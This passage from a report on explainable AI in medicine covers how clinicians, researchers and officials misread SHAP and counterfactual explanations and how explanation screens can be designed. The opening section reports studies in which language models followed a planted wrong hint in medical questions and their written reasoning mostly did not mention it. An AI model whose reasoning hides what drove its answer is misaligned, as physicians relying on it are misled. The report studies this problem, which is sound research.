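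This test probably exaggerates the problem. If three findings point to the same diagnosis, deleting one may leave the answer unchanged even though the model used all three. Redundancy might also explain the odd result that deletions changed correct answers less often than incorrect ones. Bolla and colleagues suspect that the models reached correct answers by shortcuts and justified them afterwards, but easy questions may instead contain more clues than are needed to answer them.

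A planted hint gives clearer evidence, because the experimenter knows what influenced the answer. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues took 100 medical questions and added a line to each saying that a wrong option was correct. Three leading commercial models of 2025 chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. The explanations from ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude's mentioned it about half the time. When a model is used on a hospital ward, an earlier doctor's mistaken diagnosis in the notes might influence its answer in the same way, and its explanation might not mention that diagnosis.

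Newer models may not share every weakness of older ones. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites an experiment in which reordering the answer options cut accuracy by up to 36%, but the models' reasoning never mentioned the order. Afolabi and colleagues found that the position of the correct option had little influence on their three models. But even without planted cues, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports examples in which a model's reasoning leaves out important parts of its decision.

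### Why easy explanations mislead

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* measured how often people go beyond what an explanation shows. Its 200 participants lived in the UK, and 79% had little or no knowledge of machine learning. They read about a home health system that predicts the risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). The models were simple enough for the explanations to be exactly right, so the researchers could attribute errors to how participants read the explanations rather than to flaws in them.

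Each participant saw four types of explanation. Feature importance ranked the inputs by their overall weight in the model. A decision surface showed how the prediction changed as two inputs varied and the rest stayed fixed. The other two were a counterfactual and the model itself, drawn as a tree or written as an equation. For each one, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. Only one of the two could be judged true or false from the explanation.

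When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, 85% of answers were right for decision surfaces, 68% for feature importance, 53% for counterfactuals and 50% for the model itself. When it didn't, participants did best with counterfactuals, at 39%, compared with the 33% expected from guessing at random among three answers. One such statement about feature importance was that raising BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk. Participants couldn't tell from the ranking, because it shows how much an input matters but not in which direction. Those who misread feature importance were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't tell.

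An easy explanation can be misread more, for several possible reasons. A reader who understands a bar chart at once gets no signal that anything is missing. The researchers point to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to believe they understand something more deeply than they do. They also suspect confirmation bias, which may lead readers to assume that the inputs shown are the most important ones. Counterfactuals may protect readers by seeming incomplete. Participants rated them lowest of the four types for sufficient detail, and someone who notices a gap is probably more willing to answer "cannot infer".

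The evidence for this trade-off is weaker than the study's title suggests. On the open statements, only counterfactuals differed clearly from the rest. Feature importance and decision surfaces did not do clearly worse than the model itself, which participants found hardest to understand. Participants also judged different statements for each explanation type, and they could answer some of them from general knowledge. Many people know that a high BMI goes with diabetes, so some who marked the BMI statement as true may not have misread the chart.

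The open statement for counterfactuals asked only about the importance of inputs, so the experiment did not test whether counterfactuals encourage causal misreading. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) found that they do. Participants read that an AI system predicted a low salary for a man called Tom. Some also read counterfactuals, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. Compared with participants who saw only the prediction, they were more willing to recommend such changes to raise his salary, but they did not rate the factors as better predictors. In a second experiment, a note that AI systems learn correlations, not causes, reduced willingness to recommend the changes to the level of participants who had seen no counterfactuals.

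The two salary experiments had 364 lay participants, and the first found only a small effect. Counterfactuals also made no clear difference for education and job sector, which people already believed to affect pay. A physician with firm views about antibiotics may be similarly hard to persuade. Still, a sentence on the screen can prevent some misreading, as the note did, and a 2026 experiment tested corrections for explanations like those on the ward. Technical knowledge may offer less protection. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, a technical background helped people read what an explanation showed but made no clear difference to whether they noticed what it left open. Even data scientists misread the charts their own tools produce.

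## Explanations for physicians

If even data scientists misread these charts, a ward physician with a few minutes to spare will need a screen designed to make them easier to interpret. Most of the evidence on how to design that screen comes from asking clinicians what they want. Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, reviewed 16 such studies from 2020 to 2024 and compiled design recommendations. They call the recommendations preliminary, and several come from a single study.

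### What clinicians prefer

*Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) reports interviews in Germany with 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist. They discussed a prototype that uses seven blood values to predict decompensation, a sudden worsening of heart failure. Each participant saw three explanations of the same prediction: a SHAP bar chart, a table of three counterfactuals, and a rule stating that two of the blood values were enough to put the patient at high risk. Twelve of the 15 ranked the SHAP chart first, and many praised how quickly they could take in its bars and colours.

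Fourteen of the 15 participants said the chart helped them understand the prediction. Yet seven were unclear about the SHAP values, even though the interviewers had briefly explained how to read each display, so at least six participants said the chart helped while being unclear about the values. One cardiologist said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." A short clarification usually cleared up the confusion. Six participants also misread the counterfactual table, mistaking its three separate scenarios for three points in time.

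*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 39 nurses and physicians at two US health systems about explanations of a model that predicts death or a move to intensive care. Participants rated feature attributions, counterfactuals and rules for five synthetic patients. On a scale from −2 to 2, their average agreement that they understood the explanation was 0.88 for attributions, 0.67 for counterfactuals and 0.66 for rules. But participants were rating their own understanding, and the survey didn't test it with questions that had right answers.

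Participants in that survey also ranked the signs that a patient was at high risk, and could change their ranking after each explanation. Attributions changed the rankings most. Brown and colleagues see this as a benefit, because an explanation can draw attention to something a clinician has overlooked. The changes could equally reflect a misreading, if participants mistook an input's weight in the model for its importance in the patient.

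Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, compared three kinds of explanation for a prediction of whether a COVID-19 patient needed to be in hospital. Ten clinicians in Pavia, Italy, each judged ten past cases. The infectious disease specialists preferred SHAP in 72% of their answers, and the emergency physicians in 44%. The emergency physicians often chose a small decision tree, which one of them likened to the mental flowcharts that emergency staff use. *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion* also reports that the staff who run heart-lung machines during surgery preferred decision trees.

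Half of the predictions in Pavia differed from what doctors had actually decided, yet the clinicians agreed with 86% of all predictions, so they must have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones. Some of those cases may have been borderline, and nobody judged cases without explanations, so the explanations may not have caused this. Still, the clinicians liked SHAP but were clearly not good at spotting errors with it.

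Showing that people read a chart correctly requires asking them questions with known answers, as some experiments have done with health workers. Preferring a chart or finding it clear is not evidence of reading it correctly. Preferences still matter to a designer because physicians will skip a display they find tiresome.

### What comes first, and how many factors

The estimate should come first, with its outcome and time window, such as "a 20% risk of death or intensive care within 48 hours". A physician who saw the bars first might mistake the +16 for the woman's risk, and one who saw only "20%" might mistake it for the probability that she has sepsis. The reasons should come next, with further detail available on request. Clinicians in four of the studies that Van Dort and colleagues reviewed asked for this arrangement. Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2023), in *Co-design of Human-centered,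 Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support*, adopted it when they redesigned an interface they had tested with health workers. However, a physician in a hurry may never open the further detail, so any warning that affects treatment has to be visible without opening it.

In the survey by Brown and colleagues, 30 of 39 clinicians preferred a list of the few most important inputs to the full list. A short list keeps readers from treating an input's half-point contribution as a clinical finding. But an explanation can also be too short. In the German interviews, ten of the 15 participants found the rule with two blood values simplistic.

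Physicians may also take a short list to mean that the inputs left out don't matter. Suppose a model has 22 inputs and the screen shows five. If each of the 17 hidden inputs added one point, together they would outweigh the woman's lactate. A final bar for "all other inputs" prevents this misreading and takes up one line.

Many clinicians also want to see several types of explanation together, including 18 of the 39 in the US survey. But two methods can give different reasons for the same prediction. Rahman and colleagues showed their 14 Australian intensive care doctors and nurses two such cases. In the first, one method put the vital sign that had triggered the alarm at the top of its list, and the other left it out. In the second, both methods listed it but ranked it differently.

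The participants were mostly untroubled by the conflict. Nearly all of them took an explanation as a prompt to review the patient, which is a sensible way to use an alert. Three said that different evidence can lead to the same decision, and six trusted an accurate prediction more than an accurate explanation. But every prediction they saw was correct, so the interviews don't show how they would react to a false alarm with a plausible explanation. The conflict would also matter more to a physician who treated the factor at the top of the list instead of examining the patient.

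A physician at the bedside cannot determine why the methods conflict, which is a question for researchers. The first layer of the explanation should therefore use one method, and the second layer can name that method.

### Terms, reference ranges and uncertainty

The woman's antibiotics might appear in a model as "abx_24h = 1". Translating this into clinical terms spares the physician from guessing what it means. Even familiar abbreviations can be unclear. A clinician in one of the reviewed studies saw "PPM" and wondered whether it meant a permanent pacemaker. But a translation can add meaning that isn't in the variable. "Antibiotics given" is accurate. "Infection under treatment" adds a diagnosis that nobody has confirmed, and "responding to antibiotics" is the misreading the designer wants to avoid.

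Designers can also group variables under clinical headings. *CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that predicts the risk of psychosis from interview transcripts. Standard SHAP output for text assigns each word a share of the prediction, and 28 clinical experts rated a chart of these words 2.18 out of 5 for interpretability. They rated a chart that combined the words into symptoms, such as suspiciousness, 3.71.

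Grouping inputs hides information when their shares have opposite signs. If the woman's chart combined lactate and antibiotics under "infection", it would show a single bar of +10. Physicians could no longer misread the −6 for antibiotics, but they also couldn't see that a treatment had lowered the output. A physician who knows that the treatment lowered the output can ask whether the estimate is falsely reassuring.

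Clinicians often ask for normal ranges and trends. In the German interviews, a heart failure nurse said normal ranges would complete the SHAP chart, and a cardiologist said that for several blood values the trend matters more than a single reading. If the screen shows "lactate 4.0 mmol/L (normal up to 2.0)", the physician can check the value against the notes and is less likely to mistake the +16 for a measure of how abnormal the lactate is.

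However, the normal range and the chart's starting value are different points of comparison. A lactate of 1.8 is normal but could still raise the estimate if most patients on the ward have lower values, and a physician might mistake this for a fault. Using red for both abnormal results and inputs that raise the estimate can add to the confusion.

Physicians may also mistake extra clinical data for part of the explanation. In one study that Van Dort and colleagues reviewed, a system showed vital signs and laboratory results near a severity score for chest X-rays, and physicians wrongly assumed the score took them into account. Putting such data in a separate panel with its own heading would make this mistake less likely, though it takes up space.

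Six of the 14 Australian participants wanted to know how certain a prediction was or whether it might be biased. Giving predictions as whole numbers is a modest first step toward conveying uncertainty. In one of the reviewed studies, a cardiologist objected that there may be no evidence to justify a figure as precise as 58.6%.

A hospital can also report its own results. Suppose that 105 of 500 earlier patients with estimates near 20% deteriorated. This count shows the physician that 20% is a frequency among patients with similar estimates, and such counts would also reveal a badly calibrated model. A statistician would add that the true frequency probably lies between 17% and 25%, but a physician might then think the woman's own risk must lie in that range. The range describes the average for the group, in which some patients may be at 5% and others at 60%. The plain count is therefore safer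 for most readers.

### Limits of use

Van Dort and colleagues found that clinicians commonly used the listed factors to work out what they could change in a patient, although developers had not designed most of the models for this. In the German interviews, one cardiologist likewise said that the counterfactuals show "which therapeutic paths we should pursue". Another feared that the table of counterfactuals might prompt someone to give a blood transfusion, because it linked a higher haemoglobin to a lower risk. A third would have taken the SHAP chart into account when setting doses.

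A general notice such as "for decision support only" doesn't address this error. A useful warning identifies the entry and the conclusion to avoid, as in "The antibiotics figure does not show a treatment effect." A note about correlation was enough to correct lay readers in the salary experiment, but a physician who sees the same warning at every login may stop reading it.

A warning also doesn't answer the physician's question about what to do. Participants in eight of the 16 reviewed studies wanted information they could act on, and Van Dort and colleagues suspect that limitations would be of little use to them without suggested actions. The screen can direct the physician to a source that does support treatment decisions, such as the hospital's sepsis protocol.

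Physicians also need to know what the model leaves out. The woman's model uses only two inputs, so her blood pressure and confusion don't affect the 20% estimate. A physician who assumes the estimate already accounts for them will give them too little weight.

### Text or chart

Bars show the relative size of the shares at a glance, and a sentence can state the direction and the unit, which readers of a chart may get wrong. The evidence on which format people prefer is mixed. Clinicians in two of the reviewed studies wanted tables or graphs instead of paragraphs for important data. The experts who rated the psychosis system gave their highest score, 4.32 out of 5, to a symptom chart with a written summary.

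That result is weaker than it looks, because three text-only formats scored between 4.08 and 4.25, and the differences among these and the combined format were not statistically significant. Five raters also judged how well each format matched clinical reasoning and intuition. They again scored the combined format at or near the top, but five is a very small sample. Psychiatric interviews also consist of words, so a written summary suits them better than it suits a numerical lactate result.

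How the system produces these summaries matters more for misreading. SHAP selects the symptom that contributed most to the prediction, and a language model then summarises what the patient said about that symptom. The summary describes the patient, but the reader may take it for an account of how the prediction was reached. In an automated check by Fong and colleagues, 6.76% of statements in the summaries contradicted the source.

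Physicians can also trust text explanations more without making better decisions. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 physicians each diagnosed 40 cases of lung disease with advice from a conversational system. The system presented its explanation as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or text with highlighted passages. Physicians trusted the highlighted text most, at 4.17 out of 5 compared with 3.02 for the table, and it was the most common favourite. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between formats, but it was above 95% for all four, which left little room for a difference.

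A small chart with short fixed sentences is a reasonable compromise for the woman's screen, because the developers can check each fixed sentence once, whereas a language model may make a new error for each patient.

### When to show nothing

A system doesn't have to explain every output. The Australian participants thought explanations were often unnecessary for decisions such as allocating a bed or ordering routine blood tests. *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* reports that not all clinicians in HIV care wanted explanations, and that clinicians mostly looked for them only in particular cases. In one study that Van Dort and colleagues reviewed, dietitians checked the factors behind a malnutrition score when they doubted it.

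Hiding the reasons until a physician asks for them saves time and prevents hasty conclusions from a glance at the bars. But physicians who open the explanation only when they disagree with an output will miss bad reasons behind the outputs they accept. They may also ignore alerts that come without reasons, as the dispatchers in Copenhagen perhaps did.

The case for withholding an explanation is stronger when the estimate itself is unsound, for example because the last lactate result is 30 hours old or the patient belongs to a group the developers excluded. A tidy chart would lend credibility to a number nobody should use. The system should also withhold the estimate and display the reason, because a physician could read an empty space as low risk.

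### The woman's screen

The table shows a version for the physician that follows from these choices. The new figures in it are as invented as the patient.

| Part of the screen | Text |
|---|---|
| Estimate | Risk of death or intensive care within 48 hours: 20%. Average estimate for all ward patients: 10%. |
| Reasons, beside two bars | Compared with that average, lactate of 4.0 mmol/L (normal up to 2.0) adds 16 percentage points to the estimate. "Antibiotics given" subtracts 6. |
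| Warning, directly below | The antibiotics figure does not show a treatment effect. Do not use it to decide whether to continue, stop or change antibiotics. |
| Left out | The estimate uses only lactate and antibiotics. Blood pressure, confusion and your own examination have no effect on it. |
| Treatment | See the hospital's sepsis protocol. |
| On request | Lactate was 2.8 at 08:00 and 4.0 at 14:00. Only the latest value affects the estimate. |
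| On request | Of 500 earlier patients here with an estimate near 20%, 105 deteriorated. |
| On request | The 10% is not this patient's earlier risk. Adding the 6 points back does not give the estimate without antibiotics. |

This version answers one of the physician's three questions, why the estimate is above average. It also helps the physician judge whether the estimate fits the patient, by making it possible to compare the lactate with the notes and see which signs the model ignores. It refers the physician to the protocol for how to lower the patient's risk. In the earlier example of over-reliance, the line about what the estimate leaves out would have given the physician a reason to overrule the system.

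A more drastic design would omit the antibiotics bar. This would prevent the treatment misreading more reliably than any warning, but the remaining bar would no longer account for the full rise from 10% to 20%. It would also hide the model's use of treatment data from the physician, who is best placed to notice when that is a problem.

### Whether clinical wording persuades too much

The sentences in the table are deliberately dry. A language model could have written, "Her lactate points to failing circulation, but early antibiotics have contained part of the danger." This sounds like a colleague's judgement, and it would still sound like one if the model were badly calibrated.

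There is some evidence that such wording affects trust. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites research in which people kept trusting incorrect outputs because of the fluency and framing of language models' explanations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, links over-reliance and similar biases to time pressure and to explanations that clinicians found highly reassuring. Both are likely on a ward at night. Panigutti and colleagues found that plain-language explanations raised health workers' trust, but their experiment looked at correct suggestions, for which more trust is welcome.

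*Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing*, a 2025 paper on a language model that reads clinical notes, reports a less worrying result. A senior endocrinologist assessed a few patients before and after seeing the model's written explanations. The explanations never changed the endocrinologist's mind, even though some sounded plausible while overstating weak signals. The paper concludes that they do not seem unduly persuasive, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one specialist who had already formed an opinion. A junior doctor who reads the explanation first may be easier to sway.

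Explanations can also reduce unwarranted trust. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, another review, found that explanations often reduced clinicians' trust in systems that made many errors, though not in every study. Experiments have directly tested the separate question of whether explanations help physicians catch a particular piece of wrong advice.

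None of these studies compared dry and clinical wording for the same doubtful output, so the size of the effect on physicians is unknown. It is safer to use clinical words for the inputs and to describe what is happening in the patient's body only if that information comes from a source other than the model. A physician who reads that lactate "adds 16 points to the estimate" knows that the sentence is about an estimate. The scores for written summaries suggest that some physicians will like these explanations less.

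## Explanations for researchers

The physician's screen omits several facts that a researcher needs, including the attribution method and the staff's tendency to give antibiotics more often to patients with high lactate. Neither of these would change tonight's decision about the woman, but nobody could interpret a published +16 without them.

A model developer uses explanations to check whether a model relies on entries it shouldn't. An epidemiologist can use them to find faults in the data, such as hundreds of patients with an identical lactate because software filled in missing results with the average. A clinical researcher may want to draw hypotheses about the disease from them, as the developers in Zurich hoped to find unknown patterns. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) distinguishes explaining a model from studying the natural phenomenon behind it, and argues that importance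 scores suited to one purpose may not suit the other.

### Why correct methods can disagree

The woman's model shows how this happens. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that lactate is either high or normal, and that 100 patients on the ward fall into the following groups.

| | Antibiotics given | Antibiotics not given |
|---|---|---|
| High lactate | 10 patients, output 20% | 10 patients, output 40% |
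| Normal lactate | 20 patients, output 2% | 60 patients, output 6% |

The average output is 10%, as on her chart. Half of the patients with high lactate have had antibiotics, compared with a quarter of the others, so the two inputs are correlated.

The chart's +16 and −6 come from conditional SHAP, the version that averages over patients who share the known entry, such as the 20 in the top row for the 30%. Interventional SHAP, the version that fills in the unknown entry from a reference group, uses all 100 patients here. Since 30 of them received antibiotics and 20 have high lactate, its values are:

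$$v(\text{lactate})=0.3\times 20+0.7\times 40=34$$

$$v(\text{antibiotics})=0.2\times 20+0.8\times 2=5.6$$

Averaging over the two orders, as before, gives +19.2 for lactate and −9.2 for antibiotics. These shares also add up to the ten-point difference between 10% and 20%.

Lactate still ranks first, but the ranking changes if the developers add a third entry, the day's highest lactate. Suppose this entry is high whenever the latest lactate is high, and the model receives it but ignores it. Interventional SHAP gives the new entry zero, which ranks it last. Conditional SHAP gives it +8.7 and antibiotics −7.3, so the unused entry ties with the latest lactate for first place. The two tie because each alone is equally informative about the output.

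Both results are correct. A developer who wants to know whether losing that entry would affect the output needs the zero, while a researcher who wants to know which measurements carry information about the output needs the 8.7. Interventional SHAP, however, runs the model on impossible patients, such as one whose latest lactate is high although the day's highest is normal. Conditional SHAP requires an estimate of how all the inputs depend on each other, which is difficult with many inputs. For models made of decision trees, Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting the interventional version by default and discussing the conditional one when the correlation is meaningful.

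The comparison group and the question can also change the ranking, even with the original two inputs:

| Calculation for the woman | Lactate | Antibiotics | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional SHAP, compared with all patients | +16 | −6 | Lactate |
| Interventional SHAP, compared with all patients | +19.2 | −9.2 | Lactate |
| SHAP, compared with patients who have high lactate | 0 | −10 | Antibiotics |
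| Changing one entry and running the model again | +18 | −20 | Antibiotics |

The last row, unlike the others, gives the right numbers for a developer who wants to know how the model responds to a change. Setting her lactate to normal would lower the output from 20% to 2%, and setting antibiotics to "not given" would raise it to 40%. Adding these effects together doesn't produce a useful number.

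Some methods use slopes instead. LIME makes many altered copies of a patient's data, runs the model on them and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, explain that LIME's scores approximate how fast the output changes with each input, while SHAP values divide up the output. Sarpong and Commey use the function $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$ to show how much a slope and a share can differ. Between $x=0$ and $x=1$ the output rises by 0.993, and a method that divides up this rise credits all of it to the input. But the curve is almost flat at $x=1$, with a slope of 0.034, so a method based on the slope there gives the input little importance.

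Some data scientists think that importance scores combine the effect of slightly changing an input with the effect of removing it, two effects that Dennis Collaris calls incompatible. He and Hilde Weerts, both of Eindhoven University of Technology, interviewed data scientists for a study published in 2022, and discuss it in *Data scientists don’t always ask questions persistently enough*, an article in the university magazine Cursor. Many interviewees had expectations that didn't match the methods. The interviews don't show how common this confusion is.

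Methods also give conflicting results on real data. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues, 2025) compared local explanation methods for tree models on synthetic and public datasets and found marked differences in the size and sign of the scores.

Sarpong and Commey propose a sequence of checks for such cases. The researcher first confirms that both methods explain the same output and define the inputs in the same way, then compares their starting points and how they treat missing inputs, and finally measures any sampling error. A remaining disagreement is worth reporting only if all of these match. Most of the conflicts in the woman's table would disappear at the second step.

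### From one patient to many

The common way to get a global explanation from SHAP values is to average their absolute values. Across the 100 patients, conditional SHAP gives an average of 8.1 points for lactate and 2.2 for antibiotics. The lactate average describes no actual patient, because lactate lowers the output by about five points for the 80 patients with normal values and raises it by 16 or 25 points for the other 20. *Summarize with Caution* (2022) tests this kind of averaging on income data and a US health survey, and recommends caution, especially when people use the resulting feature ranking to judge fairness. A plot with one dot per patient avoids the problem but is harder to read.

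The ranking may also depend on which patients are in the data. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* (Zhang, Xu and Smith, September 2026) recommends repeating the SHAP analysis on 1,000 bootstrap samples, which are random redraws of the same patients, or with several random seeds. The guide advises rejecting a model if its top inputs change rank substantially or switch direction. To learn whether slightly different patients would have produced a different model, the researcher has to refit the model on each redraw. Recalculating the shares for one fixed model reveals only noise in the explanation.

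Zhang and colleagues also want researchers to reject models whose main inputs have no plausible mechanism. This advice is riskier, because the reversed but correct effect of age in Carriero and colleagues' kidney simulation might have failed such a test. An implausible input is a good reason to inspect the data, but it isn't enough on its own to reject the model.

Researchers need to check performance by subgroup separately, because attributions can't reveal it. Of the 500 earlier patients with an estimate near 20%, 105 deteriorated, which looks like good calibration. But if 76 of the 400 patients under 75 deteriorated (19%) and 29 of the 100 older patients did (29%), the model may be underestimating the risk for older patients. Each older patient's chart would still add up correctly to 20%, and none would show age, because it isn't an input. With only 100 older patients, their true rate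 of deterioration could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 38%, so the researcher should collect more cases before reporting a fault.

### How technical readers go wrong

The most detailed evidence on technical readers comes from *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020). The researchers watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore a model that predicted people's incomes. Five used SHAP, and six used charts of an additive model, with one curve for each input. The researchers had planted faults in the data, for example by replacing the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age, so the predictions spiked at that age. Four of the 11 noticed something wrong. One participant who saw the spike said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it".

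The 11 participants identified 2.5 of six issues on average. This average overstates how well they found hidden faults, because two of the six issues were not hidden faults. One of those two was whether a model trained on 1994 data would still work, and ten participants saw the problem. The other four issues were faults planted in the data, and participants noticed them in only 11 of 44 possible instances. They nevertheless rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

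Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Only 5.6% accurately described what the score axis of a local explanation represented, and another 16.4% were partly right. More than half didn't understand it at all, and often mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the recorded outcomes. About half the respondents saw charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These respondents had less confidence in the model but were no less willing to deploy it.

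More experienced respondents read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. Respondents also read the additive model's charts more accurately than the SHAP charts, which is a good reason to fit an additive model alongside a more complex one. Zhang and colleagues similarly recommend keeping a directly readable model as a benchmark, and the readable model may predict as well as the complex one.

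A newer study, *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), found that data scientists read explanations more accurately but were similarly confused about causes. Its 12 expert and 11 novice participants received a SHAP tutorial and a model of who survived the sinking of the Titanic. On ten multiple-choice questions, the novices averaged 80.9% and the experts 74.2%. The groups are too small to conclude that novices read better, but expertise gave no large advantage. Confidence was about 6 out of 7 in both groups.

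The experts skimmed the charts, while the novices studied them closely and tended to treat them as the truth. Several experts blamed SHAP for oddities that came from the data or the model, and only two correctly told the three apart. A developer who makes this mistake will discard the chart and leave the fault in the data or model uncorrected. The experts also asked how the software had calculated the values and what settings it had used. One wondered whether a value of −0.86 was a slope, the confusion Collaris and Weerts had described.

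In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), most of the ten machine learning practitioners used an explanation tool successfully but struggled with its starting value, the prior probability, which is how common an outcome is before anyone looks at the inputs. The paper concludes that experienced users also need tutorials. Tutorials alone are probably not enough, since participants in Kaur's and Naqvi's studies had them.

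None of these studies tested clinical researchers. An epidemiologist used to checking for confounding may be less likely than a data scientist to read a SHAP value as a causal effect, but perhaps more likely to miss that the values are in log-odds.

### The reporting checklist and causal claims

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. Three items define the question by specifying the model and output explained, what counts as an input, and the starting point. Four describe the method, including how it treats missing inputs, how it samples them and how large the approximation error is. The last three cover evidence, such as whether randomising the model's weights changes the explanation, and which known weaknesses apply.

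Their worked example, a credit-risk model with 14 inputs, takes one paragraph. They state that the comparison uses 1,000 reference records and that the SHAP values were computed exactly. They also warn that interventional SHAP understates the joint effect of income and debt-to-income ratio, because the two have a correlation of 0.71. A clinical paper could easily include this much detail in its methods section.

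Sarpong and Commey propose the checklist but don't test whether it prevents misreading. The checklist also doesn't include calibration or performance by subgroup, which Zhang and colleagues recommend. It has an item for numerical measures of faithfulness (how well an explanation matches the model's behaviour) or stability, but good scores on such measures don't mean that people will benefit. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. The usual numerical measures poorly predicted how clear people found an explanation. No version made decisions more accurate than showing no explanation, though explanations made people more confident.

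Sarpong and Commey also list three kinds of causal statement that they say have appeared in published papers. They don't name or count the papers, so the list gives no idea of how common the errors are. Applied to the woman, the statements would be:

| Published form of the claim | The woman's version | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| An input caused the prediction | High lactate caused the 20% | The +16 is an average over comparisons, not the result of changing her entry |
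| One more unit of the input would change the prediction by its attribution | Another 1 mmol/L of lactate would add 16 points | The 16 points belong to her whole lactate value, not to one unit |
| One input matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon | Lactate matters more than antibiotics in deterioration | The shares describe the model, and their order depends on the comparison |

The first claim is the easiest to correct. Anyone who can run the model can change the lactate entry and report that the output falls to 2%. This is a causal statement about the software and needs no assumptions about the disease. The third claim is the most tempting for a clinical researcher because it sounds like a finding. Zhang and colleagues cite a model of *E. coli* infection in intensive care in which sedative use was among the most influential inputs. Sedatives might increase the risk of infection,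 but sedated patients are also more likely to have breathing tubes and catheters. The SHAP ranking can't distinguish between these explanations.

### The researcher's version

For researchers, the woman's explanation can be a page in a report, with every patient's shares in an accompanying file. Naqvi's experts preferred dense plots that let them compare patients, but plain bars are probably enough for a single prediction. Collaris and colleagues ran two experiments with 546 people, aimed at lay readers, and found that bar charts worked as well as waterfall plots, which stack the shares from the starting value to the output. Force plots, which set opposing shares against each other along one line, seemed to work worse.

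The details in this version that haven't appeared before are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and training data | Decision trees with two inputs, trained on this hospital's ward admissions from 2019 to 2023 |
| Output explained | Estimated probability of death or intensive care within 48 hours. Shares are in percentage points, not log-odds. |
| Comparison population | 5,000 later admissions to the same wards, with an average estimate of 10% |
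| Method | Conditional SHAP, calculated exactly |
| This patient | Lactate +16, antibiotics −6. Interventional SHAP gives +19.2 and −9.2. |
| All patients | Average size of share: lactate 8.1, antibiotics 2.2. See the plot for direction and spread. |
| Correlated inputs | 50% of patients with high lactate received antibiotics, and 25% of the others |
| Changed entries | Output with antibiotics "not given": 40%. Output with normal lactate: 2%. These are not effects of treatment. |
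| Stability | After refitting on 1,000 bootstrap samples, lactate ranked first in 1,000 models. Antibiotics lowered this patient's output in 870. |
| Performance near 20% | 105 of 500 patients deteriorated: 76 of 400 under 75, and 29 of 100 aged 75 or over |
| Causal status | Associations only. The records don't show how closely staff were watching each patient. |

This version answers the researcher's questions about which inputs matter across all patients and whose records trained the model, but not whether the link with lactate is causal. It also gives the researcher something to investigate about antibiotics. If close watching explains the −6, treated and untreated patients whom staff checked equally often should deteriorate at similar rates. To test this, the researcher would have to collect the observation times. Adding those times to the model and seeing the −6 shrink would not settle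 the question, because conditional SHAP divides credit among correlated inputs, as it did with the two lactate entries.

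## Explanations for public officials

An official deciding whether a region's hospitals should use the woman's system won't treat her and has little use for the reasons behind her 20%. Planners and outbreak teams divide up limited staff, beds and tests, so they decide whether to buy the system and what estimate should trigger an alert. Regulators judge whether the system is good enough to sell or use, and whether it fails a particular group of patients. A planner might accept a mediocre system that makes good use of nurses' time, while a regulator might object to one that works for most patients but not for older ones. Both make decisions about populations, so they need counts of what happened to many patients.

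### From one patient to 10,000 admissions

Suppose the region first runs the system silently on 10,000 admissions. The system calculates estimates but shows them to nobody, so they can't influence treatment. Patients in the region are less ill than those at the woman's hospital, and their average estimate is 6.5% rather than 10%. At a threshold of 12%, the system flags 1,000 patients, whose estimates average 20%. If the model is calibrated, the expected number of true cases and the number of reviews per case are:

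$$1{,}000\times 0.20=200\qquad\qquad \frac{1{,}000}{200}=5$$

Staff would review five patients for each one who deteriorates. At 15 minutes a review, that is 250 hours of work.

The ratio of five to one says nothing about the patients without a flag. The other 9,000 have an average estimate of 5%, so about 450 of them should deteriorate too. The system would therefore flag only 200 of 650 cases, and an official who saw only the ratio might buy a system that misses more than two-thirds of them. Changing the threshold trades missed cases against work:

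| Alert threshold | Patients flagged | Expected cases among them | Share of all 650 cases | Reviews per case | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 250 | 90 | 14% | 2.8 | 63 hours |
| 12% | 1,000 | 200 | 31% | 5 | 250 hours |
| 8% | 2,500 | 350 | 54% | 7.1 | 625 hours |

Lowering the threshold from 12% to 8% adds 1,500 reviews and finds 150 more cases, which is ten reviews for each extra case. The average of 7.1 reviews per case understates the added work. The model can't determine the right threshold, because that depends on what the nurses would otherwise be doing and how much harm a missed case causes. A single threshold may not suit every hospital, as Epic's sepsis scores at Michigan and Emory showed.

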